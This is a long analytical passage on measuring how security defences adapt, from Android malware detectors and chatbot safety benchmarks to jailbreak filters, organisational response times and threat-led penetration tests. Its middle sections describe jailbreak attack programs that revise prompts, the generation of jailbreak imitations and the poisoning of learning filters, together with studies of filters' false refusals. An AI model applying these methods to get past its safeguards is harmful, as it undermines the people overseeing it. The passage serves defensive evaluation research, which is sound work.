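Two recent benchmarks cover 2013 to 2025, except 2015, for which the source archive had too few usable apps. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled about a million apps and described each by its code and declared permissions. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, used 858,859 apps and added records of what each app does when it runs and a map of how its functions call one another. The F1 scores below, on a scale from 0 to 100, are for LightGBM, a standard learning method, without updates:

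| Test | Trained on | Close to training | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LAMDA* | 2013–2014 | 97.5 | 59.5 | 47.2 |
| *McNdroid*, code and permissions only | 2013 | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| *McNdroid*, best combination of information | 2013 | 92.6 | 39.7 | 47.9 |

In *LAMDA*, nearly all of the decay came from missed malware. The share of malware that the detector missed rose from 1.7% to 50.5% and then to 64.1%. The share of harmless apps it wrongly flagged fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so an operator who tracked only false alarms would have seen an improvement.

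The miss rates are more reliable than the F1 scores. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, contrary to the third constraint, but couldn't find enough malware for some years, so F1 varies with the proportion of malware as well as with the detector's ability. The averages also hide large differences between years, and performance did not always decline steadily. With combined information, the *McNdroid* detector did better in 2018–2025 than in 2016–2017.

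No company would run a detector from 2014 unchanged until 2025. The later columns mainly show how much the apps changed, and they give a baseline for judging detectors that update.

### Old safety tests and fresh ones

For chatbots, researchers can also write new test material on demand. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, used a language model to write harmful requests based on documented AI incidents, and filtered out those that strayed from the intended subject. They then compared how models ranked on these fresh requests and on an existing set of nine safety tests. The table shows seven of the 14 models in their main comparison, which date from March and April 2026 or earlier:

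| Model | Existing tests: safe responses (%) | Fresh tests: safe responses (%) | Existing rank | Fresh rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3 | 99.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Phi-4 | 99.0 | 86.7 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.3 | 68.0 | 6 | 12 |
| GPT-5 mini | 95.6 | 96.9 | 9 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8 | 51.7 | 10 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 93.1 | 55.5 | 12 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6 | 99.1 | 14 | 3 |

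The study measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. For safety, τ was −0.016, so the existing ranking was no better than chance at predicting which of two models would do better on fresh requests.

Novelty explains only part of this mismatch. Seven of the nine existing tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, as the fresh tests do, but the other two check whether its output contains harmful language. When Deniz and colleagues used only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670, so the rankings agreed on about 84% of model pairs. They conclude that mixing different properties is a general flaw of safety leaderboards, but their check against a second leaderboard, HELM Safety, provides little support for this. On ten shared models, HELM's overall average agreed with the fresh ranking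 slightly better (τ = 0.600) than its refusal tests alone did (τ = 0.511).

The falls in score also partly reflect harder requests, not just new ones. Deniz and colleagues selected fresh requests that were difficult and on which models disagreed, which accounts for part of Llama's 42-point fall. The ranking on the fresh requests seems dependable, since three separately generated versions of the test ordered the models almost identically. Fresh requests don't always change the ranking, and on factual questions the top four models kept exactly the same order.

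### Testers who respond to the defence

Later malware and fresh requests may be new to a defence, but nobody designed them to defeat that defence. *TIF* (2025), a study of how to slow the decay of malware detectors, therefore limits its conclusions to natural change and treats deliberate evasion as a separate question. Defences that hold against a fixed set of attacks often fail against testers who adapt their attacks. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), cites a study in which adaptive testers got past eight defences for AI agents about half the time.

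A figure like this means little without the tester's budget, which can be measured in attempts, hours of work or money. Attack success is better written as a function, S(b), the share of the tester's goals reached within budget b. If b is the number of attempts, and each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then S(b) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵇ.

Suppose each attempt against defence A has a 1% chance of success, whatever the attacker's goal. Defence B blocks every attempt at 90% of goals, but attempts at the other 10% succeed half the time.

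| Attempts per goal | Defence A: goals reached (%) | Defence B: goals reached (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 10.0 |

A is better for up to ten attempts, and B is better from the eleventh. A test with one attempt per goal would favour A, although B is the better choice against a persistent attacker.

Testers who learn from each failure will usually do better than the formula predicts. An evaluator can measure how much this learning helps by giving a second group the same number of attempts without telling them what the defence blocked. The curve depends on the testers' skill, so a flat curve may mean a strong defence or weak testers. Two defences are comparable only if they have similar false refusal rates and equally capable testers attacked both with the same budget.

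### Letting the defence update

Any of these tests can measure adaptation if the defence may change along the way. Pendlebury and colleagues tried this with their two malware detectors. Each month, the software selected the apps with the most uncertain predictions, and the researchers supplied the correct labels and retrained the detector. The AUT over 24 months rose with the number of labels:

| Apps labelled | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
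|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The frozen detector serves as the stateless run here, and the gain is the difference from it. Labelling 1% of the apps gave both detectors more than a third of the gain from labelling all of them, and gave Drebin more than half. An average company can label about 80 apps a day, according to an estimate quoted in the study, so 709 labels would take about nine days of work spread over two years.

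Drebin's AUT also rose to 0.72 without further training when the classifier left uncertain apps unclassified, but this left 10,283 apps for people to check.

In *McNdroid*, updating slowed the decay but did not stop it. With 400 new labels a month and only code and permission information, one updating method scored 95.9 on apps from 2014 and 70.5 on apps from 2018 to 2025. Another, CADE, fell from 92.4 to 20.6, below the frozen LightGBM detector's 35.7. Kamol and colleagues built the updating and frozen detectors differently, so the differences between their scores do not reflect updating alone.

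Choosing uncertain cases for labelling also misses new malware that a detector confidently classifies as harmless, much as plain-prose misinformation never triggered AdaptiveGuard's retraining. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* therefore tracks each month whether a detector's errors still receive lower confidence than its correct decisions. If they no longer do, the detector will select the wrong apps for labelling, and a larger labelling budget will help less than the table suggests.

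## Measuring how quickly a defence learns from a new attack

The updating malware detectors learned from hundreds of labelled apps, but a chatbot's operator may have only one or two examples of a new attack before others start copying it. To measure how well a defence learns from so little, a tester shows it a few successful examples, lets it update, and then checks how often the same attack still works, how often unseen variants work, and how often the defence refuses harmless requests.

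The same attack, its variants and harmless requests need separate scores. A defence that has only memorised the wording of the examples will stop the same attack but not its variants. If a defence has instead learned to block everything, it will stop both, and the problem will show up only in its score on harmless requests.

### Rapid Response

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this design for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Attackers had broken even strong new defences within hours of release, so the researchers asked how well a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

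They used six known kinds of attack against three language models, each behind a filter that checks incoming messages. The defence saw between 1 and 25 successful examples of each kind. Another language model then worked out the strategy behind an example and wrote imitations aimed at other harmful requests, about 1,000 per kind of attack. Peng and colleagues call this step *proliferation*. They compared five ways of using the results:

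| Method | What the update does | Performance on variants, compared with the same attack |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the filter on attacks and harmless requests | Smaller loss |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the filter the five most similar stored attacks | Smaller loss |
| Regex | Adds text patterns and blocks any message that matches | Larger loss |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of messages | Larger loss |
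| Defense prompt | Adds a safety reminder to the user's message | Sometimes better |

Guard fine-tuning did best. After one example of each kind, attack success fell by an average of 99.6% on the same attacks and 93.6% on the variants. These are relative reductions, so an attack that used to work half the time would now work 0.2% of the time, while a variant with the same starting rate would work 3.2% of the time, or 16 times as often.

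Much of the learning came from the imitations. When the filter trained only on repeated copies of the single example, attack success averaged 12% across the same attacks and variants. With 1,000 imitations per kind, it averaged about 1.3%. "Learning from one example" here means learning from one real example and a thousand synthetic ones, so a report should give both counts.

The harmless requests were real messages to ChatGPT, with inappropriate content removed. Fine-tuning barely increased refusals of these messages, but Peng and colleagues had adjusted the filter's threshold after training to keep its refusal rate the same. This is a fair way to compare defences. However, they acknowledge that the filter may partly have learned what this collection of messages looks like. Harmless requests that resemble attacks would be a harder test.

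### A test on later attacks

Anthropic has since adopted the method as one of the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, aiming to strengthen filters within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier filter. The company split the prompts by date and trained a filter on imitations of the earlier half. Attack success on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. False refusals on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A test on ordinary chat messages might well have missed this increase, because few of them concern advanced biology.

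Creating the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. The time a defence takes to learn can therefore be a small part of an organisation's total response time.

### Storing lessons instead of retraining

Two systems from 2026 learn without changing the model's weights. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026), a language model judge reads the full record of each task an AI agent completes. If the judge finds that the agent did something harmful, the software stores the record and writes a short policy describing the warning signs and the right response. It groups related policies under more general ones. Before each later task, it adds the most relevant policies to the agent's instructions.

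The researchers tested this against two attack programs that revise their prompts after seeing the agent's responses. The table compares it with the best of four defences that do not learn from the agent's failures:

| Model | Attack program | No defence: attack success (%) | Best other defence (%) | Self-Evolving Defense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0 | 79.7 | 17.8 |
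| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0 | 35.2 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3 | 23.1 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1 | 13.9 | 10.5 |

The advantage is very large on DeepSeek's model but under four points in three of the six rows. These defences also differ in more than their ability to learn. In a cleaner comparison, one copy of the system stopped learning after the first 100 harmful requests while another continued. With GLM-5.2 under attack from X-Teaming, cumulative attack success was 23.4% without a defence, 13.4% with the copy that stopped learning and 9.4% with the copy that continued. The gap between the last two figures understates the value of later learning, because both include the first 100 requests, when the copies were the same.

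The policies also made the agent a little worse at harmless work. On one set of harmless tasks, a fixed collection of policies lowered the agent's score from 66.9% to 64.7% and raised false refusals from 0% to 5.1%. When the system kept learning during these tasks, the score fell to 63.1%. Some harmless tasks contain steps that look harmful on their own, so the judge marked those tasks as failures and the new policies blocked similar ones.

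Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, try to prevent this by storing two sets of conditions for each attack strategy: when to block a request, and when to allow a harmless one that resembles it. In their test, Membrane first learned from five kinds of attack and then faced a stream of a sixth, mixed with harmless requests. It had to decide on each request before learning from it. Six of the 12 streams show the range of results:

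| Setting | Withheld attack | Attack success, frozen → learning (%) | False refusals, frozen → learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Scrambled text | 15.0 → 0.7 | 5.0 → 4.8 |
| Chat | Persuasion | 46.6 → 27.0 | 2.5 → 5.4 |
| Chat | Repeated refinement | 17.2 → 16.4 | 5.0 → 5.1 |
| Agent | Nested instructions | 31.2 → 1.8 | 7.4 → 13.0 |
| Agent | Persuasion | 73.9 → 34.5 | 5.1 → 17.0 |
| Agent | Self-adapting | 53.4 → 39.9 | 4.5 → 9.4 |

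Attack success fell in all 12 streams, but false refusals rose in 11 of them. Choi and colleagues combine the two in an equally weighted score, and by that measure learning almost always helped. But in most real services harmless requests far outnumber attacks, so an increase in false refusals from 5.1% to 17.0% could outweigh even a large fall in attack success.

The test also supplied a matching harmless request with each attack, which made learning easier. A real operator would have to find or write these requests. When the researchers removed this paired learning in a separate test, average false refusals rose from 3.5% to 15.3% for chat and from 6.3% to 26.2% for agents.

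### The examples-seen curve

A curve of attack success against the number of real examples seen is a natural summary of such tests. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead plotted the share of attacks blocked after each example. For each of ten kinds of attack, they updated the filter on one prompt at a time and tested it on 50 others. The filter reached its best block rate after a median of two updates, with a range of 2 to 38.

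The curve has to be read together with the false refusal rate, which a combined score such as F1 may hide. When Yang and colleagues retrained all of their filter's weights, it blocked 100% of the new attacks and had an F1 of 0.80 on 314 safe and 640 unsafe ordinary prompts. If F1 treats the unsafe prompts as the ones to find, a filter that blocked every prompt would also score 0.80 (2 × 640 ÷ (2 × 640 + 314)). The F1 score can't show whether the retrained filter did this, but a separate false refusal rate could.

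The curve also needs a check that the defence still handles older attacks. Ming and colleagues built one into Sangfor's release rule, which allows an updated filter into service only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Other tests largely omit this check. Peng and colleagues supplied examples of all six attacks together, so their test could not show whether learning a new attack weakens the defence against earlier ones. Yang and colleagues updated one filter for ten attacks in sequence, but after each update they scored it only on the current attack.

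Suppose three defences start out equal. A new attack succeeds 60% of the time, older attacks succeed 5% of the time, and each defence wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests. They then learn from up to 25 examples:

| Measure | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of unseen variants after 1 example (%) | 3 | 25 | 20 |
| Success of unseen variants after 5 examples (%) | 1 | 10 | 8 |
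| Success of unseen variants after 25 examples (%) | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| False refusals after 25 examples (%) | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Success of older attacks after 25 examples (%) | 2 | 5 | 30 |

A clearly learns fastest. Suppose a service receives 100,000 harmless requests a day, along with 100 attempts at variants of the new attack and 100 at older ones. After 25 examples, A lets 3 attacks through and refuses 15,000 harmless requests. B lets 11 through and refuses 3,000, while C lets 34 through and refuses 2,000.

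If the operator considers one successful attack as bad as 100 false refusals, the daily harm is equivalent to 15,300 false refusals for A, 4,100 for B and 5,400 for C. A learns fastest but is by far the worst choice. A tester who ignored older attacks would rate C above B.

A stops 8 more attacks than B but produces 12,000 more false refusals, so it is the best choice only if one successful attack is worse than 1,500 false refusals. That may be a reasonable judgement for a filter that blocks help with weapons. CNAS, an American think tank, observes that defenders facing powerful attacks often have to overcorrect, and gives the deliberately cautious safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as an example (CNAS, 2026).

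### Someone has to notice the first success

All these curves start with an example that somebody has already identified as an attack. Peng and colleagues assume the operator can recognise harmful answers after the model has sent them. Yang and colleagues used only attack prompts that their detector had already flagged as unusual, which leaves out the attacks it missed, from which the defence would never start learning.

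An operator can include this step by estimating d, the share of new attacks that come to its attention in time:

overall attack success = d × success after learning + (1 − d) × success before learning

If the operator of defence B notices half of new attacks (d = 50%), the overall attack success rate is 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 60% = 33%. A defence that learns more slowly and only reduces attack success to 20% does better if its operator notices 90% of new attacks, with an overall rate of 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24%.

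Anthropic finds jailbreaks through slower but more accurate filters that check conversations afterwards, outside researchers who earn rewards for reporting them, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets. An automatic judge can do part of this work. In the chat version of Membrane's test, replacing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones changed the final combined score by at most 1.6 points for any attack. However, the test used familiar benchmark requests, and a judge may do worse on something like Sangfor's plain-prose misinformation. In the main experiments on Self-Evolving Defense, the judge was the same model as the agent, so the two may miss the same attacks.

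### Variants that are too similar

Low attack success on variants is weak evidence of learning if the variants hardly differ from the original attack. One variant in *Rapid Response* was just a longer version of the same attack. A defence can also learn patterns typical of the model that wrote its training examples. Peng and colleagues mention similarity between the attacking and imitating models as a possible influence on their results.

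It helps to test a defence on variants from a different source than its training examples. Sangfor trained its filter on imitations of attacks from its own traffic and also tested it on published versions of three of those attacks. The final filter scored between 0.8 and 4.6 points lower on the published versions than on Sangfor's traffic, which suggests that it had learned more than one generator's style. Anthropic's later prompts were written by people rather than a generator, but they came from the same testing effort as the earlier ones, so some testers may have reused old techniques.

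Attackers who can probe the updated defence provide a tougher test. Against an undefended agent, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 of 100 harmful requests, after a median of three rounds of revision. Against Self-Evolving Defense, it succeeded on only 10, after a median of 11.5 rounds. This result covers only one attack program, which tries a limited range of strategies. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their system may be less effective against attacks very different from its past failures, because it may not find a relevant policy.

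### Teaching a defence the wrong lesson

If a defence learns from its users, an attacker can plant misleading examples to make it allow harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. This is called *poisoning*. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that with 1% of the training data poisoned, a filter updated by the Rapid Response method blocked up to 100% of targeted harmless requests or missed up to 96% of attacks.

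Membrane held up better in its own test. When attackers could influence it only through the normal learning process, a 20% poisoning rate raised attack success from 2.1% to 2.5% and, in a separate test, false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%. Attackers who could write directly to its memory raised false refusals to 32.1%. Giving unchecked entries a tenth of the usual weight brought false refusals back to 10.8%.

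The two studies used different attacks and test material, so they don't show that written memories are generally safer than retraining. One plausible reason for the difference is that Membrane's filter can disregard its stored entries, whereas retraining changes the filter itself. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows both the filter's instructions and the contents of its memory.

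Checking examples before the defence learns from them reduces the risk of poisoning but takes time. Sangfor keeps its human confirmation step partly for this reason. It also retrains each version from the original base model, so its engineers can discard a bad update without any of it carrying into the next version. A test that measured only learning speed would show the confirmation step only as a delay, so testers should also run the defence with some misleading examples and report how attack success and false refusals change.

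## Timing an organisation's response to a new threat

At both Anthropic and Sangfor, retraining a filter is only part of the response to a new attack. The rest depends on people and procedures, which a test of the filter doesn't measure. Measuring the whole response requires a record of when the organisation learned of the threat, what it did next and how long each step took.

### Three clocks

In May 2026, a Korean security practitioner proposed three such times in the essay *How do we measure adaptive capability?*. Each is an average over all the new threats in a period. The last column shows the essay's sample results:

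| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | Sample result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to analyse | The organisation receives a warning | Staff have documented which systems the threat affects and how urgent it is | 8 hours |
| Mean time to patch or protect | The analysis ends | Staff have applied a patch or a temporary measure | 24 hours |
| Mean time to search again | Staff confirm a new pattern | They have searched all their systems for the same pattern and updated the list of suspects | 6 hours |

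The warning may be an internal alert, a supplier's notice or a new entry in the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. Temporary measures, such as blocking certain traffic or taking an exposed service off the internet, stop the protection clock because waiting for a perfect patch often means acting too late. The repeated search is for the same weakness elsewhere, such as the same software library in another service. According to the essay, AI and automation help most at this step.

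The scorecard also has two entries without a time. One records who checked the automated results (in the sample, an engineer and a team lead). The other records what the organisation added to its later controls (in the sample, some detection rules and a review checklist) so that it doesn't have to learn the same lesson again.

Suppose the warning in the sample arrives at 9:00 on Monday. Staff finish the analysis at 17:00 and protect the first system at 17:00 on Tuesday, 32 hours after the warning. They also need six hours to search for other affected systems. If they start the search as soon as the analysis ends, they finish at 23:00 on Monday and can protect all the affected systems together on Tuesday. If they start it only after protecting the first system, the search ends 38 hours after the warning. Protecting the other systems may take another 24 hours, so the last one could stay exposed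 for 62 hours. Both responses produce the same scorecard because it doesn't record when the search took place. It should therefore include the time from the warning until the last affected system is safe.

The essay includes no measure of how long the permanent repair takes, since the time to protection ends once a temporary measure is in place. The essay's only check on the permanent repair is whether the organisation has a procedure for making temporary measures permanent, which is a fixed checklist item.

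The essay is a proposal, and it offers no data showing that organisations with shorter times suffer fewer or smaller breaches. Its figures of 8, 24 and 6 hours are illustrations. Its practical advice for getting started is that a security manager should decide which warnings start the clock, make someone responsible for ending the analysis, agree on temporary measures in advance, define how far each search goes, and choose who checks the results.

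The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), a guide for security managers, asks a simpler question: what is the fastest security change the company has made to a live system in the past year? The answer must be a real example, not a policy. It is easy to check, but it shows only how fast the organisation can be at its best, and a company that once reacted in three hours may usually take three weeks.

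### Times to detect and recover

The three clocks resemble older measures that engineers use for system failures. *Mean time to detect* is the average time from the start of a failure until someone notices it. *Mean time to recover* is the average time from the start of the failure until normal service returns, so it includes detection time. Brown explains in *What is MTTR?* that a team that takes 40 minutes to recover, 25 of them spent detecting the failure, should work on its alerts first.

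The abbreviations for response times are ambiguous. Brown lists four meanings of MTTR (mean time to repair, recover, respond or resolve), and the same incident can have an MTTR of five minutes or four hours depending on which is used. MTTA usually means the mean time to *acknowledge* an alert, but the Korean essay uses it for the mean time to *analyse* a threat. A team that answers alerts within five minutes and analyses them within eight hours could truthfully report either figure as its MTTA.

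The new clocks start when a warning arrives, so they leave out any time before it. If attackers have already been using a flaw for ten days by then, the 32 hours in the sample are only 12% of the 272 hours of exposure. But the new clocks also work for threats that never lead to an attack. Times to detect and recover can be measured only after something goes wrong, while a company receives many warnings about flaws that nobody has used against it and can time its response to each one.

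Measuring the time to detect an attack also requires knowing when it began. Investigators may never establish this for a real intrusion, but a simulation records it. Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, simulated attacks on a factory and measured the times to detection and containment from the attacker's first action. As with detection delays in game environments, the averages leave out attacks that the defence missed, so Ghanem also reports how often the attacker succeeded. When a defence that adjusts itself replaced fixed controls, the attacker's success rate fell from 24.7% to 3.3% and the mean time to detect fell by 74%.

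### Why averages mislead

Mean time to repair comes from manufacturing. According to Dark Reading, machine parts wore out predictably enough for an average repair time to be a useful estimate. Software incidents vary much more. InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* reports that 53% of incidents in a public database called the VOID were over within two hours, as far as outsiders could tell. A few last for days. In the talk *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash (2022), who started the database, mentions one that took 116 hours because engineers were updating some logs and were not very worried about it.

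Suppose a security team responds to ten new threats in each half of a year. From warning to protection, it takes the following numbers of hours:

- First half: 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 20, 26, 30, 40, 234
- Second half: 10, 14, 18, 22, 28, 30, 34, 36, 38, 50

| Measure | First half | Second half | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 hours | 28 hours | Better |
| Median | 17 hours | 29 hours | Worse |
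| Share protected within 24 hours | 60% | 40% | Worse |
| Longest response | 234 hours | 50 hours | Better |

The mean response time improves by 30% even though the typical response has become much slower, because one threat accounts for more than half of the first period's total. If that threat was minor, the team has got worse, but if it was the one attackers were actually using, the second period may have been safer.

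The mean can also improve because a slow case is still open. If the 234-hour case is unresolved when the team writes its report, and the team averages only closed cases, the mean for the first half falls to 18 hours. The share protected within 24 hours stays at 60%, provided the team counts open cases as failures once they pass the limit. However, that share counts a response that is an hour late the same as one that is nine days late. With only ten threats in each half, the fall from 60% to 40% could easily be due to chance.

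More data help less than one might expect. Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 study published by Google, took incidents from three unnamed companies and repeatedly split them at random into two groups. In one group, he shortened every incident by 10%, as if the company had bought a product that worked. He then compared the two means. Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results:

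| Company | Incidents in 2019 | Simulations in which the improvement looked like a deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| A | 173 | 38% |
| B | 103 | 40% |
| C | 609 | 20% |

The incident counts come from Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022). Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, and the mean again moved in the wrong direction about a third of the time. People still use the metric. In 2026, a guest on Google's own reliability podcast said that Davidovič had discredited it but that it had come back.

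Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, accepts that the mean is misleading but objects to giving up on durations. He simulated incidents with a median of about 70 minutes, 5% of which lasted longer than nine hours. He compared geometric means, which a few very long incidents distort less, and calculated how often a real improvement would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance:

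| Incidents before and after | True reduction | How often the test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 96% |
| 100 | 25% | 38% |
| 100 | 50% | 97% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years to confirm a 10% improvement in its response times, but only two to confirm that it had halved them. Most security teams have fewer cases to work with. Benninghoff cites research estimating that an organisation has one large public security incident every three to ten years. Even with 12 new threats before a change and 12 after it, the same test would detect a halving only about a quarter of the time. An organisation could realistically collect that many cases by timing its responses to warnings instead of breaches, but a drop from 32 hours to 28 over a year would still not be evidence of improvement.

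Benninghoff proposes pooling data, since 80 organisations can collect in one year what one would collect in 80. Brown considers comparisons between companies unreliable because each decides what counts as an incident and when the clock starts and stops, so published averages mostly reflect those choices. The two positions are compatible if an outside body sets the rules. The Korean essay expresses the hope that an insurer or regulator will use the three clocks, which would first need such rules.

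The starting time matters most. Suppose a supplier publishes a warning at 18:00 on Friday, and an analyst opens it at 8:00 on Monday and finishes analysing it at 16:00. The analysis took 8 hours from opening and 70 from publication. Staff whose bonus depends on the figure have a reason to prefer the 8-hour one. Using a public timestamp, such as the date of an entry in the government's list, prevents them from choosing the starting time. The end of the analysis is harder to fix, because a hurried note about scope and priority can mark it as complete just as a careful one can.

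A long response doesn't necessarily mean a serious incident either. In Nash's data, duration had almost no relation to severity. Brown recommends a separate figure for each level of severity, which is sensible, but each figure would then be based on even fewer incidents. Nash would rather count the people and teams involved in each incident and the colleagues who read the reports afterwards, and would also study near misses. These counts are closer to what an organisation learns, though staff can inflate readership as easily as they can delay the start of timing.

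Nouman, writing for the professional association ISACA in 2026, makes the more basic objection that mean time to respond and the number of closed vulnerabilities measure activity rather than exposure, and that they assume a stable set of systems and human attackers. A company may respond faster every quarter while its employees adopt AI tools that the security team doesn't know about. On the Korean scorecard, such a team could finish its analysis in eight hours and wrongly conclude that a threat affects none of its systems.

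Nouman wants boards to ask what share of the company's AI use is visible, how many of its accounts belong to machines and which automated decisions nobody can audit. These questions would reveal the gap, but the answers describe the company on a single day, not how it reacts to a new threat. Nouman also says metrics must predict the probability of a breach, but offers no evidence that the proposed ones do. The proposed metrics make more sense as an addition to timing measures than as a replacement.

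### Measuring the service lost

A response time also doesn't measure how well the organisation functioned in the meantime. Alexander Kott and Igor Linkov, two researchers at US Army laboratories, have long argued for measuring this directly, as in *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* (2021). The usual method is a *resilience curve*, a recovery curve for a system under attack, whose main result is an area.

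*Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience* (2023) outlines the test. The system carries out a typical job while testers attack it, and they record how well it performs throughout. They then divide its average performance by its normal performance. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) gives two versions of the measure:

resilience loss = area between the expected and the actual performance curves

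resilience ratio = area under the actual curve ÷ area under the expected curve

Suppose an attack reduces company A's service to 40% of normal for 8 hours. A temporary measure then raises it to 80%, and full service returns 24 hours later. Company A loses the equivalent of 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 24 = 9.6 hours of normal service. Company B responds to the same attack by switching everything off, and restores full service after 9.6 hours. B recovers more than three times as fast as A (9.6 hours against 32), but customers of both companies lose the same amount of service.

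The ratio depends on the length of the measurement period. Both companies score 0.87 over three days but 0.99 over a 30-day month, which makes the same loss look much smaller. Reporting the loss in hours avoids this, as long as the system recovers before the measurement ends.

A large area may also reflect a strong attack rather than a weak defence, a problem raised in *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021). In *Resilience Revisited* (2026), a simulated attack on one solar plant reduced a power grid's performance by 3.8%. The grid recovered within 1.45 seconds, and the loss was 0.03. A simulated attack on several parts of the grid at once led to a collapse and a loss of 1.01, 33 times as much. Comparing two defences by area is therefore fair only if both face the same attack.

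*Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience* (2023) adds that an area reveals little about the processes behind it. Its researchers therefore try to estimate separately how strongly the malware pulls performance down and how strongly the defences push it back up. *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (2023) describes a related experiment in which malware attacked a vehicle's fan controller and reduced fuel efficiency until someone reinstalled the controller's software. Starting the attack later only moved the curve along the time axis, so the vehicle's response didn't depend on when the attack came. An attack near the end of a trip would, however, leave less time for the loss to build up.

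When a system has several jobs, the vehicle study combines their scores as a root mean square (the square root of the average squared score). This favours uneven results. With two equally important jobs, a system that keeps 90% of one and 10% of the other scores 0.64, while one that keeps half of both scores 0.50. If the job kept at 10% is ambulance dispatch, the higher score is hard to defend, so each job needs its own score.

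The area also does not capture quiet theft. If an intruder copies a customer database without disrupting service, the company still gets a perfect score. Resilience curves suit attacks on availability, such as ransomware, better than espionage, for which time to detect remains the more useful measure.

### Creating a new threat on purpose

Serious attacks are rare and attackers choose when they happen, but an organisation can schedule a simulated one. The most realistic kind of exercise is *threat-led penetration testing*, in which hired testers attack a company's live systems using real attackers' methods. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes how to run these tests in Europe. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires them for some financial firms, including significant banks, which must hold one at least every three years according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes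 TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

Inside the company, only a small *control team* knows about the test. Outside it, the authority's test managers, the testers and a threat intelligence provider also know. The company's defenders, called the *blue team*, do not know about the test. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) explains that staff who expected a test would be more alert than usual, which would change the result.

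The intelligence provider usually spends about four weeks studying likely attackers and the company's weak points. The testers then have at least 12 weeks for the attack. If they get stuck, the control team may give them information or access, known as a *leg-up*, so that the later stages still take place. The testers must deliver their report within four weeks of the end of the attack, and the defenders must deliver theirs within ten weeks, according to *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*.

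These are deadlines for the test, not targets for the defenders, and TIBER-EU explicitly has no "pass or fail". The defenders can still be timed accurately, because the testers know when each step of the attack began. If the testers enter the network on day 9, and the defenders raise a correct alarm on day 33 and shut them out on day 35, the time to detect is 24 days and the time to contain is 2. After a real intrusion, investigators might never learn that the attackers entered on day 9.

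If the control team gave the testers their access (a "leg-up"), the test can't measure how long a real attacker would have needed to get in, though it can still measure how long the defenders took to notice someone inside. If the defenders catch the testers early, the rules allow, as a last resort, "catch-and-release", in which the defenders let the testers continue. Any later response times come from people who know that a test is under way.

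Afterwards, the defenders and testers replay the attack together and compare what each side did and saw. They also hold a *purple teaming* exercise, in which they discuss other ways the attack could have gone or try them on live systems. The defenders can learn which traces they overlooked and which steps would have worked against them. NVISO's *What's new for TIBER-EU?* (2025) notes that the framework left unclear whether a limited joint exercise during the attack could replace the one at the end.

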